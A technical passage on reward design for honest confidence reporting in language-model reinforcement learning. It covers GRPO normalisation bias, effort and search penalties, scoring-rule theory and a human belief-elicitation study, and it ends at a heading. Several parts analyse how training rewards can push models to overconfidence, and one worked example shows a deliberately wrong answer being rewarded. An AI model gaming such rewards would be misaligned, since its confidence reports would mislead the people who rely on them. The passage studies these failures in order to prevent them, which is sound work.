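The division stretches tightly clustered rewards to a standard width, but it stretches noise along with signal, so it doesn't reliably fix a flat reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus noise and concludes that normalisation helps when rewards are reliable but does harm when they are noisy and close together, as scores near the honest report are.

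Normalisation also changes which report wins, because the standard deviation depends on the outcome. The first section followed four outputs that gave the same answer with confidences of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. If the answer is right, their Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.057. If it is wrong, the standard deviation is 0.168. Dividing by these numbers gives the following advantages:

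| Report | If the answer is right | If it is wrong | Average at a belief of 0.7 | Average without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −1.50 | +1.28 | −0.66 | +0.005 |
| 0.70 | −0.26 | +0.51 | −0.03 | +0.015 |
| 0.80 | +0.62 | −0.39 | +0.32 | +0.005 |
| 0.90 | +1.14 | −1.40 | +0.38 | −0.025 |

Without normalisation, the honest report has the highest average advantage and a report of 0.90 has the lowest, but with normalisation, 0.90 has the highest. This happens because overconfidence brings a large penalty when the answer is wrong, and the division in normalisation shrinks that penalty most.

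A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one does not have this problem. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), GRPO with this reward maximises an increasing function of the chance of a correct answer, so the best behaviour stays the same. A setting that works well for training on correctness can therefore cause problems once a developer adds an honesty reward.

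### The shifted target

Ye and colleagues derive the report that normalised training favours when a whole group shares one outcome. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the rewards if the answer is right, and σ₀ the same if it is wrong. In a large group, the expected update points towards the best report for a model with the belief

target = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

The target equals p only if the two standard deviations are equal. If reports gather closely around some value c, their standard deviations can be read off the slopes of the scoring rule. The reward for a right answer changes at the rate (1 − c)·w(c), and the reward for a wrong one at the rate c·w(c). So σ₁ is proportional to 1 − c and σ₀ to c, which gives

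target = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

The steepness cancels again, so every smooth proper scoring rule has the same problem when reports are close together. With a belief of 0.70 and reports near 0.70, the target is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.85. When the reports reach 0.85, the target rises to about 0.93, and when they reach 0.93, it rises to about 0.97.

The formula is simpler in odds, the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. The target's odds are the belief's odds times the odds of the current reports. At a belief of 0.70 the odds are 7 to 3, so the target's odds are always 2.33 times those of the current reports. This pushes the reports towards 1, and they don't settle at any value below it. Beliefs below 0.5 push the reports towards 0 in the same way. At exactly 0.5 the target equals the current reports, so a wrong report isn't corrected.

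When a model's reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the rewards have the same standard deviation under either outcome, so training at first moves the reports towards the truth. As the reports gather near the truth, the target starts to drift away from it. A short pilot run could therefore show calibration improving before it gets worse.

Ye and colleagues stress that their result describes the direction of a single update, for a fixed model and a large group. It does not prove where training ends. With more than two outcomes, the target for each outcome is proportional to its probability divided by its standard deviation. The distortion sharpens the forecast if the more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations, but it can also flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes.

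The distortion arises differently if each output in a group has its own answer. Suppose that the reward is the Brier score plus 1 for a right answer, that groups contain eight outputs, and that reports have a standard deviation of 0.05 around a belief of 0.70. In about 6% of groups, all eight answers are right, so the rewards differ only because of confidence. Their standard deviation is about 0.03, compared with roughly 0.6 in a group with both right and wrong answers. Normalisation therefore gives the all-right groups about twenty times the weight per comparison, and in these groups higher confidence always earns more reward. Adding up the weights over all groups gives a target of about 0.87 rather than 0.70.

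### Experiments with and without normalisation

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each category with a hidden rate of "yes" answers. They trained a minimal model to pick a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category, using the log score as the reward. They then used results from real experiments to train Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells.

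They compared GRPO with two methods that do not divide by the group's standard deviation. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) subtracts a learned prediction of the reward.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulated data | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with normalisation | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
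| GRPO without normalisation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

In the simulation, normalised GRPO pushed reports to 0.99 for every category with a rate above 0.5 and to 0.01 for every category with a rate below 0.5, as the odds formula predicts. For rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, these reports are off by about 0.24 on average, which matches the measured error. The failure did not show up in accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls.

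For the gene data, Bereket and Leskovec chose the best checkpoint of the other three methods and evaluated the normalised run at the same late point, although its validation reward had started to fall much earlier. The figure of 0.292 is therefore the error late in normalised training, and a developer who stopped early would have seen a smaller error.

The effect also appears in a much larger model. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, to search news articles and forecast events, with 16 forecasts per group and no KL penalty. They ran the Brier and log rewards with and without normalisation and kept everything else the same within each pair. The table gives the Brier score of the final models, added up over all possible outcomes, so lower is better and 2 is the worst:

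| Training reward | With normalisation | Without normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so normalised training with the log reward made the forecasts worse than no training. The first row overstates the effect on honesty because the normalised Brier run produced 121 unusable forecasts out of 3,188, while the other Brier run produced 3, and each was scored as 2. Without them, the normalised run scores about 0.714 and the other about 0.672, less than half the original gap. The log runs had 10 and 13 unusable forecasts, so their gap is almost unaffected.

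On forecasts that were usable in both runs of a pair, removing normalisation significantly improved the scores under both rewards. It did not significantly change how often the top outcome was correct. Normalisation mostly harmed calibration, and the normalised models were too confident.

Evidence from another kind of reward suggests that such calculations predict what trained models do. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines a bonus for giving varied answers. With four answers per group, normalisation was predicted to move the point where training settles from 0.875 to 0.686, and a model with 9 billion parameters settled at 0.695. The shift varied irregularly with group size, so changing the number of answers per group can alter the bias.

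### Settings to check

The first setting is division by the standard deviation, which a developer should turn off for an honesty reward. Subtracting the average is safe. Ye and colleagues prove that when G outputs share an outcome, this subtraction multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G and leaves its direction unchanged, so a group of 16 shrinks the update by about 6%. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) subtracts only the average under a Brier reward because of Bereket and Leskovec's result, but Wang and colleagues describe also dividing by the standard deviation as typical for training confidence. A simulation with known rates, like the one above, can check a training setup with little compute before a full run.

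Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch avoids a separate divisor for each outcome, but it can change the reward's weight relative to other parts of training. Deka (2026), in *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*, examined a training recipe for small biomedical text classifiers that combines ordinary supervised learning with a proper-score reward. The recipe adds random noise to the model's outputs and reduces it during training, so the rewards get closer together. Dividing by their shrinking standard deviation made the reward term 3.6 times too large at first and about 15 times too large at the end. The recipe was 2.5 to 3.0 points less accurate than supervised training alone. Replacing its baseline with the average of the other samples and dropping the division recovered 1.5 to 2.5 of those points. After a standard correction to the probabilities, calibration was similar across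 methods.

If the algorithm adds several rewards together and then normalises the sum, the reward that varies most dominates, as *Decomposer* (2026) points out in a study of transcribing music into programs. Within a group, correctness usually varies far more than honesty. *GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them, which keeps distinctions that the sum would lose. For an honesty reward, normalising separately brings back the shifted target and overrides the limit on k from the previous section.

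Suppose a group has eight outputs, four of them right. Seven outputs report 0.50, and the eighth gives a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. With a correctness reward of 1 and a Brier reward at k = 1, the eighth output has an advantage of −0.28 if we subtract only the average, so training discourages it. If we normalise the two rewards separately, it loses 1.00 for correctness but gains 2.65 for honesty, for a total advantage of +1.65, so training encourages it. A designer who has chosen k carefully should add the rewards at that ratio and subtract only the average, or apply each reward to its own part of the output.

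Turning off normalisation changes how strong the KL penalty is. In the example with four reports, normalisation multiplied the honesty advantages by about 18 when the answer was right and 6 when it was wrong. Without it, the same KL coefficient β is about 6 to 18 times as strong relative to the honesty reward, so a value copied from a normalised run is probably too high. For a Brier reward at k = 1 and starting reports with a standard deviation of 0.05, the formula for inherited habits gives a remaining bias of one-sixth of the starting bias at β = 0.001, the coefficient Bereket and Leskovec used for the gene data. At β = 0.01, two-thirds of the starting bias remains.

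The last setting is the number of outcomes used to compute each reward. A developer can score a report against the success rate of several answers to the same question instead of whether a single answer is right. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) shows that the average correctness of a group of G answers is an unbiased estimate of the success rate, with variance proportional to 1/G. With 50 answers per question, the noise in the opening example falls from 0.092 to 0.013, and two questions are enough instead of 84. The model still has to produce about the same total number of answers, so the gain is steadier updates.

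Averaging also changes what the report means. *CALIBER* (2026) recommends the group's success rate for a confidence that the model states before it answers, and the correctness of the individual answer for a confidence stated afterwards. Some methods mix the two. Fan and colleagues calculate the best report when the target gives weight γ to the individual answer and the rest to the average over the group:

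best report = λ·(chance that this answer is right) + (1 − λ)·(success rate on the question), with λ = γ + (1 − γ)/G.

Suppose a model solves a question half the time, but its reasoning on one attempt supports a belief of 0.90. With γ = 0.5 and groups of eight, λ is 0.5625 and the reward favours a report of about 0.73. That report is 0.17 too low, a far larger error than those the averaging was supposed to help correct.

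Sampling more forecasts of a real event does not produce more outcomes, because every forecast is scored against the same result. Ye and colleagues got more training from each event by scoring forecasts made on several dates before it was settled. Compared with using one date per event, this lowered the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626 with the same number of events. Forecasts for one event still depend on the same chance outcome, so a developer estimating how small an error the data can correct should count the 1,028 events in that training set, not the 3,965 dated forecasting tasks.

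## Making extra effort pay

A steeper scoring rule or a better training algorithm can correct a misreport, but a model that gathers too little evidence already reports what it believes. Training favours gathering more evidence only if the expected gain in reward exceeds the penalty for the extra work.

### What one more search is worth

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and can run a search before reporting. The search is equally likely to move its belief to 0.4 or 0.6. Under the Brier score, an honest report at belief p averages −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 at 0.5 and −0.24 at both 0.4 and 0.6, so the search raises the average score by 0.01. A search that moves the belief to 0.1 or 0.9 raises the average score by 0.16, to −0.09, so a shift four times as large produces a gain sixteen times as large.

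In general, the gain is the average of G over the possible new beliefs, minus G at the old one. For small changes in belief, this is about ½·w(p) times the variance of the new belief, and for the Brier score it is exactly that variance. The gain depends on the squared change in belief, just as the shortfall depends on a square, because a model that skips the search in effect reports its old belief in place of the better one.

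Developers often penalize effort in training, because long outputs and tool calls (requests to outside software such as a search engine) take time and money. In some of their experiments, He, Zhou and colleagues (*To Think or Not to Think*, 2026) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and subtracted the length of the model's reasoning as a share of the maximum length. If the maximum were 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a reward gain of 0.01 would offset the penalty for 160 extra tokens, and a gain of 0.16 would offset the penalty for 2,560. Rechecking a calculation can easily take more than 160 tokens.

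A reward for correct answers also pays for evidence, but only if the evidence could change the answer. The table shows this for a yes-or-no question, with beliefs about the answer that the model favours before searching:

| Belief before | Belief after | Gain in Brier score | Gain in chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
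| 0.8 | 0.7 or 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 (one time in five) or 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In the third row, the model gives the same answer whatever it finds, so checking does not increase the correctness reward. It increases the honesty reward by 0.01. Even a small penalty for effort is therefore most likely to eliminate checks on answers that are already probably right.

### When an expert stops looking

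Neyman and colleagues worked out how much evidence an expert gathers in the coin-tossing problem from the first section, where each practice flip costs c. At the start, the expert considers every bias of the coin equally likely. The stopping point follows in four steps:

1. After n flips, one more raises the belief by about (1 − p)/n if it lands heads and lowers it by about p/n if it lands tails. The variance of this change is about p(1 − p)/n².
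2. Multiplying by ½·w(p) gives the expected gain stated in the first section, p(1 − p)·w(p)/(2n²).
3. The expert stops when the gain falls to c, which happens after n ≈ √(p(1 − p)·w(p)/(2c)) flips.
4. An estimate from n flips has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Substituting the stopping point gives

typical error ≈ (2p(1 − p)·c / w(p))^(1/4).

Under the Brier score, with a fair coin and a cost of 0.0001 per flip, the expert stops after √2,500 = 50 flips, with a typical error of √(0.25/50) ≈ 0.07. Going on to 200 flips would halve the error, but it would cost another 0.015 and improve the expected score by only 0.00375.

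Because of the fourth root, precision is expensive to buy. Halving the error takes four times as many flips, and the last of them earns a sixteenth as much, so the reward has to be sixteen times as large. The same increase is far more effective against a misreport:

| Reward scale k | Flips | Typical error from too little evidence | Shift from a competing pull of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.071 | 0.050 |
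| 4 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.013 |
| 16 | 200 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

Cutting the penalty per flip to a sixteenth has the same effect on the number of flips and is usually the easier change. If a model estimates its confidence by solving a problem repeatedly, and each attempt uses 500 of the 16,000 tokens in the earlier example, the penalty is about 0.03 per attempt. By the formula, the model then stops after about three attempts. To bring the typical error down to 0.05 when the belief is 0.5, the penalty would have to be no more than 0.000025 per attempt.

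The formula is exact only as the cost per flip approaches zero, but it also works well at higher costs. Neyman and colleagues ran simulations with coins of random bias. When each flip had a cost equivalent to about 0.00008 under the Brier score, the expert made 42 flips on average, and the average error was 0.0472, compared with a predicted 0.0471. When the cost was high enough that the expert made only two or three flips, the prediction was 8% too low.

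The paper compares the flips to weather forecasting, where meteorologists run a simulation from slightly different starting conditions and count how many runs produce rain. A language model that solves a problem several times and counts matching answers does something similar, except that all its attempts share the same misconceptions. More attempts give a better estimate of how often the model produces an answer, but the model needs outside evidence to detect a mistake it makes every time.

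### Ranking rules by the effort they produce

Averaged over all possible coins, the expert's error for small c is √(2/π)·(2c)^(1/4) times a number that depends only on the scoring rule:

index = ∫ (p(1 − p)/w(p))^(1/4) dp, from p = 0 to p = 1.

Neyman and colleagues call this the incentivization index, and a lower value means a smaller error once flips are cheap enough. To compare rules fairly, they scale each one so that a report of 0.5 always earns 0 and an expert who knows every coin's bias earns 1 on average. On this scale, the Brier score is twelve times its usual size. The last column below shows how much larger each rule's rewards would have to be to match the precision of the best rule:

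| Rule | Steepness at 0.5 | Steepness at 0.9 | Index | Reward multiple needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule | 12 | 129 | 0.253 | 1 |
| Log | 21 | 58 | 0.260 | 1.1 |
| Brier | 24 | 24 | 0.279 | 1.5 |
| Spherical | 27 | 13 | 0.296 | 1.9 |

The steepness of the best rule is proportional to p^(1/5)/(1 − p)^(7/5) for beliefs p above 0.5, and mirrored below 0.5. Steepness near certainty adds little to the average score, so the best rule is very steep there. Like the log score, it has no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake, so a developer would have to clip it. At 0.5 it is half as steep as the Brier score, so a competing pull there would shift reports twice as far as it would under the Brier score.

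The ranking depends on which errors matter. If the aim is to avoid the largest errors, the best steepness is proportional to p(1 − p), which gives the Beta(2,2) rule from the section on steepness. The typical error is then the same for every coin, but the average error is 11% higher than under the Brier score.

Changing the scoring rule does little to reduce average error. The best possible rule cuts the error by about a tenth compared with the Brier score, and a developer could get the same improvement by raising the Brier reward by 50%. The theory also leaves out much of what happens in training. Turtel and colleagues' Brier-trained model wrote longer answers than their log-trained one, although the log score has the lower index and gave larger rewards in the units they used.

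### A simple bet around the prior

A designer can create a much stronger incentive if they know what the model believes before it makes any effort. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) studies a forecaster who either makes an effort or does not, and whose score must lie between 0 and 1. It finds that effort raises the expected score most under a proper rule that puts all its steepness at the prior, which is the forecaster's belief before the effort.

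With a prior of 0.5, the rule is a bet in which the forecaster names the side they consider more likely and earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The graph of G is then a V with its tip at 0.5. Because the graph is not flat there, the gain is proportional to the change in belief instead of its square. Moving a belief from 0.5 to 0.49 or 0.51 earns 0.01 under the bet and 0.0001 under the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this bet is the ordinary correctness reward, which explains the large gains in the first two rows of the earlier table.

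For other priors, the bet needs different odds. Suppose a claim is true 80% of the time. A forecaster who bets against it gains 1 if it is false and loses 0.25 if it is true, while not betting scores 0. (Adding 0.25 to both options whenever the claim is true keeps the scores between 0 and 1 without changing the incentives.) At a belief of 0.8, both options are worth 0 on average. A search that is equally likely to move the belief to 0.7 or 0.9 raises the average score by 0.0625, because the forecaster then bets only at 0.7. The same search raises the average score by 0.01 under the Brier score and by nothing under a correctness reward.

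The bet gives the same reward to every report on the same side of the prior, so it does not reward accurate confidence and is proper but not strictly proper. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule makes it strictly proper. But a small share adds little steepness, so the mixture only weakly resists a competing pull. An equal mixture of the bet and the Brier score has a steepness of 1 away from the tip, half that of the Brier score alone. With this mixture, a search that moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6 raises the expected reward by 0.055. On a yes-or-no question with an even prior, the combined reward that Damani and colleagues used is twice this mixture.

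The bet also depends on placing the tip correctly. If the tip is at 0.5 and the model's belief is 0.8, a search that would move the belief to 0.7 or 0.9 earns nothing. Li and colleagues prove that misjudging the prior reduces the incentive by at most three times the size of the error. That is reassuring when a search could change the belief a lot, but not when it could change it only a little. A designer could estimate priors from the starting model's success rates on groups of similar questions, though questions within a group will still differ.

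If the designer does not know the prior, small discoveries again bring very little reward. When the best bet would create an incentive of v, the Brier score creates at least v², and Li and colleagues prove that no fixed rule can guarantee more than 32v². Another rule might therefore improve on the Brier score's guarantee by up to a factor of 32, but without information about the prior, the guaranteed incentive would still shrink at least as fast as v².

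When learning takes many steps, the best place for the tip moves with the belief. If a first search raises a belief from 0.5 to 0.7, a bet at 0.5 pays nothing for a second search that would end at 0.6 or 0.8. Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, analyse this problem for an expert who looks for a particular kind of evidence over time, such as an analyst searching a company's accounts for a red flag. A fixed rule with one final report still produces the most effort possible in any of three cases:

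- The evidence, once found, settles the question.
- Only one kind of evidence can turn up, such as red flags but not green ones.
- Finding nothing doesn't change the expert's belief.

Outside these cases, a reward that also depends on the timing of the expert's report can sometimes produce more effort. A language model working through dozens of searches often finds partial evidence in both directions, so a single bet is probably a poor fit. A smooth rule at least keeps some incentive at every belief.

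### Scoring several questions together

The usual way to score a batch of forecasts is to average the individual scores. Li and colleagues show that this can waste most of the incentive for effort when the same effort informs all the forecasts. They give the example of a student who reviews a classmate's work and predicts whether it meets each of several criteria. A careful reading may reveal one clear mistake and little else, and averaging shrinks the reward for finding it.

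One proposal is to score only the question on which the forecaster's report has the highest expected score. Suppose there are ten questions with priors of 0.5, and a careful reading independently settles each with probability 1/10. Settling a question raises its expected score from 0.5 to 1. If the final score is the average over all ten questions, careful reading raises the expected score by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Scoring only the best question increases that gain to about 0.33, because the chance of settling at least one question is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. This advantage can grow in proportion to the number of questions. The method is optimal when the possible beliefs are symmetric around the prior, and otherwise achieves at least an eighth of the best possible incentive.

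A drawback of the method for honesty training is that the forecaster can misreport without penalty on questions that do not count towards the score. It suits tasks where the developer mainly wants the model to read the evidence and rewards the accuracy of each report separately.

The result changes if each question needs its own effort, because scoring one question gives little reason to work on the rest. Hartline, Shan and colleagues study this case in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022). Take one yes-or-no question with an even prior, where an effort settles the question with probability r and is worth making only if it raises the expected reward by at least c. The reward then needs a range of at least 2c/r. With c = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that range is 0.2, while the Brier score would need 0.4. For many questions, they recommend one of two rules. The first adds up the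 individual scores and cuts off the total at fixed limits, and the second gives the full reward only if the reports reach a threshold. The better of the two is always within a constant factor of the best possible rule.

### How trained models respond to charges for effort

The language model experiments below test the basic trade-off between the value of evidence and what a model must give up to get it. They rewarded correct answers and did not score stated probabilities, so they do not test the fourth-root formula or the index.

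Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMMSearchAgent*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images with the help of text and image searches. One version received a reward for the right answer and a small one for correct formatting. Another lost 10% of its reward for a right answer if it had used any search. The table gives results on five test sets, in per cent:

| Test set | Questions with a search, no charge | With the charge | Accuracy, no charge | With the charge |
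|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVQA-test | 99.9 | 83.4 | 61.6 | 56.9 |
| InfoSeek | 100 | 83.2 | 52.1 | 49.7 |
| SimpleVQA | 99.0 | 63.4 | 58.5 | 54.7 |
| LiveVQA | 100 | 88.4 | 32.3 | 29.1 |
| MMSearch | 100 | 91.2 | 58.5 | 48.2 |

Yan and colleagues describe the search penalty as contradictory, because it penalises the model for searching even when a question requires it. But the model still earns more reward by searching if it would otherwise fail. Skipping the search is worthwhile only if the model's chance of success without it is at least 90% of its chance with it, so a model that maximised this reward would lose at most a tenth of its accuracy. The losses on the first four test sets were within that limit, at between 5% and 10%. The loss on MMSearch was 18%, which may be partly chance, since that set had only 171 questions. The model may also have learned to undervalue searching, because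 in training it searched a stored copy of Wikipedia, which helped less than the live web search used in the tests.

Rewarding every search worked no better. The model then searched on at least 98% of questions in each set, and its accuracy was lower on all five sets than with no search penalty or reward. Yan and colleagues got better results by first having the untrained model attempt each training question eight times without tools. They then rewarded searching if all eight attempts had failed, and answering directly otherwise. This reduced searching, and accuracy was slightly to moderately higher than with no penalty on four sets and 3.3 points lower on MMSearch.

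Models can also stop making extra effort when the penalty for it is too small to explain why. In *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about live video. The models could answer immediately, zoom in on recent frames, look up earlier ones or wait. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one lost 0.5, and the penalty for extra images was at most 0.03. They prove that a model earns less on average by using a tool than by answering directly if the tool raises its chance of success by less than the image penalty divided by 1.5, which here is at most two percentage points.

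Without a further reward for useful evidence, the 7-billion-parameter model stopped zooming in entirely. In the fully trained model, zooming in raised accuracy on questions about the current scene from 55.6% to 66.3%, far more than two points. Unless the training questions were much easier to guess, the penalty for zooming in cannot by itself explain why the model stopped. Before any training, this model had zoomed in on only 0.06% of questions, so reinforcement learning may have had few examples to learn from. An 8-billion-parameter model that started out zooming in on 25.6% of questions fell to 15.1%.

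The reward that fixed this comes close to directly rewarding the value of information. A frozen copy of the model calculates the log probability of the correct answer with and without the new evidence. The trained model's reward is the increase, provided that its final answer is right and its stated reason fits the tool. With this reward, the two models zoomed in on 12.3% and 25.8% of questions, and their overall accuracy was 4.7 and 5.5 points higher than without it. The reward ignores decreases, which is a weakness because evidence that randomly raises or lowers the log probability would still produce a positive reward on average.

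The evidence on length penalties is more mixed. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often lowers performance. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) attributes such losses to poor reinforcement learning settings. Its method cut output length by more than 70% while exceeding the accuracy of earlier methods. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model could still solve easy school mathematics problems with answers 90% shorter, but accuracy collapsed once answers became shorter than the model needed.

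He and colleagues offer an explanation for some of the disagreement. They sampled many answers to each question from models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Answer length made little difference to accuracy on questions that a model almost always or almost never solved. On questions it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest near the average length of its correct answers and lower for much shorter or longer answers. That partly fits the theory, since evidence is most useful when it can change the answer. But long answers may also be a sign that the model is struggling, so the pattern does not show how more reasoning would affect accuracy.

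Their training runs show more directly that reasoning can lead a model away from a right answer, unlike a coin flip, which never lowers the expert's expected score. Training with the length penalty shortened reasoning at every level of difficulty, and accuracy improved on a notable share of the partly solvable questions. Later in training, one model's outputs grew longer again despite the penalty, mainly because its wrong answers got longer. Rewarding length instead produced longer outputs that increasingly repeated the same steps.

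Several methods therefore make the charge or bonus depend on whether the effort is useful:

- *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) lowers the length penalty on harder questions, which moves computation to them from easy ones. He and colleagues' results suggest that the hardest questions may gain little from it.
- *SAAS* (2026) charges for all searches on questions that the model can answer from memory. On other questions it charges only for searches beyond the number in the shortest successful attempt.
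- *LexiHorizon* (2026) pays a bonus of 0.5% of the answer's reward for each tool call, up to 30 calls, so an answer that earns nothing gets no bonus.
- He and colleagues compare the shorter and longer halves of the sampled answers to each question, then reward whichever length was more accurate.

All four measure effort by its effect on accuracy, so they can still discourage checks that only improve the model's confidence estimates. A check that moves a belief from 0.8 to 0.7 or 0.9 does not change accuracy, so a developer who raises a length penalty until accuracy starts to fall may already have removed most such checks. Using the Brier score to set the penalty is safer, because that score gets worse when these checks disappear.

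## What people report when told how little a false report costs

Economists use scoring rules to pay people for accurate probabilities, and people can study the payoffs before they report. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether seeing the payoffs makes people more honest. Students who saw what each report would earn gave false reports about twice as often as students who saw no numbers.

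### Paying with a chance of a prize

When the Brier score is paid in money, people who dislike risk have a reason to report a probability closer to 0.5 than they believe, because this makes the two possible payments more equal. For example, someone who believes 0.8 might earn $8 plus eight times their Brier score. If their satisfaction rises with the square root of the payment, they would do best to report about 0.74.

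The binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui described in 2013, avoids this by paying either a fixed prize or nothing, with the report affecting only the chance of winning. In the experiment, the prize was $8 and the question was whether a computer had picked a red urn or a blue one. A report of q for Red won with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was Red and 1 − q² if it was Blue. These are the two parts of the Brier score with 1 added to each. Reporting their true belief gives people the best chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk.

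With a known probability of 0.8, the chances are:

| Report | Chance of $8 if Red | Chance of $8 if Blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 costs one percentage point of an $8 prize, or 8 cents on average. Reporting 0.6 costs 32 cents.

### The experiment

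The participants were students at the University of Pittsburgh, about 60 in each treatment. In each of ten rounds, a student saw on a screen the probability that the computer would pick the red urn (0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8) and reported the chance that it had done so. The right answer was the probability on the screen. The student then saw two balls drawn from the chosen urn, one at a time, and updated the report after each. The main results concern the first report, because it required no reasoning about evidence.

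The researchers told everyone that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. The treatments differed in what else the students learned:

- With full information, students read how the rule worked and saw both chances of winning change as they moved a slider. After each round they saw which urn the computer had picked and what chance of winning they had earned.
- The calculator group got all of this plus a tool that combined the two chances into one overall chance for any belief and report.
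- The group without numbers learned the size of the prize but not how a report affected the chance of winning it. They could ask for the details after the experiment, and one of the 60 did.
- The feedback group started with the same instructions as the group without numbers, but saw the chance they had earned after each round.
- The description group read in words how the computer would decide whether they won, but never saw any chances.

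The table gives the share of first reports that differed from the known probability. The last two columns cover probabilities other than 0.5 and show how many reports moved towards 0.5 or towards the nearer end of the scale.

| Treatment | All false reports | At 0.5 | At other probabilities | Towards 0.5 | Towards the nearer end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
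| Calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.1% | 25.5% | 40.5% | 8.7% | 27.5% |
| Description | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |

Many of the errors were large. With full information, the average false report was off by 0.167, an error that costs about 22 cents. Careless use of the slider doesn't explain the difference between treatments. Even if reports within five percentage points count as correct, 40.6% of reports at probabilities other than 0.5 are false with full information, compared with 14.7% without numbers. Half of the students given no numbers gave the right first report in all ten rounds, compared with 15% of those given full information.

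The extra false reports were mostly too close to 0.5. In the paper's online appendix, Danz and colleagues model each report as a weighted average of the true probability and 0.5. They estimate the weight on 0.5 at 0.22 with full information. Without numbers, the estimate is 0.03, which is not significantly different from zero. With full information, the weight was about 0.15 for probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 and 0.29 for 0.2 and 0.8, so a known probability of 0.8 produced an average report of about 0.71.

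The reports after the draws showed a similar pattern, although the students had to work out these probabilities themselves. When the correct answer was between 0.15 and 0.35 or between 0.65 and 0.85, students with full information reported exactly 0.5 in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for students without numbers.

### Learning the payoffs from results

In the feedback treatment, false reports rose from 21.7% to 34.1% over ten rounds. They became more common at probabilities other than 0.5, but by the end about three times as many had moved towards the nearer end of the scale as towards 0.5. Danz and colleagues take the rise as further evidence that knowing the payoffs pulls reports towards the centre, though this breakdown only partly supports that conclusion.

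The form of the feedback may explain the difference. Students saw the chance they had earned only for the urn the computer had picked, which was usually the likelier one. When the likelier urn is picked, a more extreme report gives a higher chance of winning. A student who reported 0.8 and learned that the urn was Red had a 96% chance of winning, and a report of 0.9 would have given 99%. Students also could not learn much from ten rounds. By the noise formula in the section on training algorithms, at a belief of 0.8 it takes about 64 outcomes before the average lead of an honest report over an error of 0.10 matches the noise. The last two rounds contain few reports, so the direction of the errors is less certain than the increase.

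### Choosing among the payoffs directly

Danz and colleagues propose two minimum conditions for what they call behavioural incentive compatibility, which means that a payment rule encourages honesty in practice as well as in theory. First, telling people about the incentives should make them report more truthfully. Second, when people choose directly among the possible payoffs, most should pick the one that is best for them in theory. The binarized rule fails the first condition in the main experiment.

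To test the second, they ran another study in which 162 participants chose from 11 pairs of lottery tickets, with no mention of beliefs or reports. Each pair matched a report under the binarized rule. One pair, for example, offered a 96% chance of $8 on the red ticket and a 36% chance on the blue. Participants knew the probability that the red ticket would count, which was either 0.2 or 0.3. When it was 0.2, 50.6% chose a pair that was too balanced and 19.8% chose one that was too extreme, so at most 30% chose the best pair. When it was 0.3, at most 43% chose the best pair.

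The rule therefore fails the second condition too, but this test was harder because participants had to work out for themselves which behaviour gave the best chance of winning. In the main experiment, the researchers had told every student which one did. The low false-report rate in the group without numbers may show mainly that people follow honest advice.

### The effect on a study of confidence

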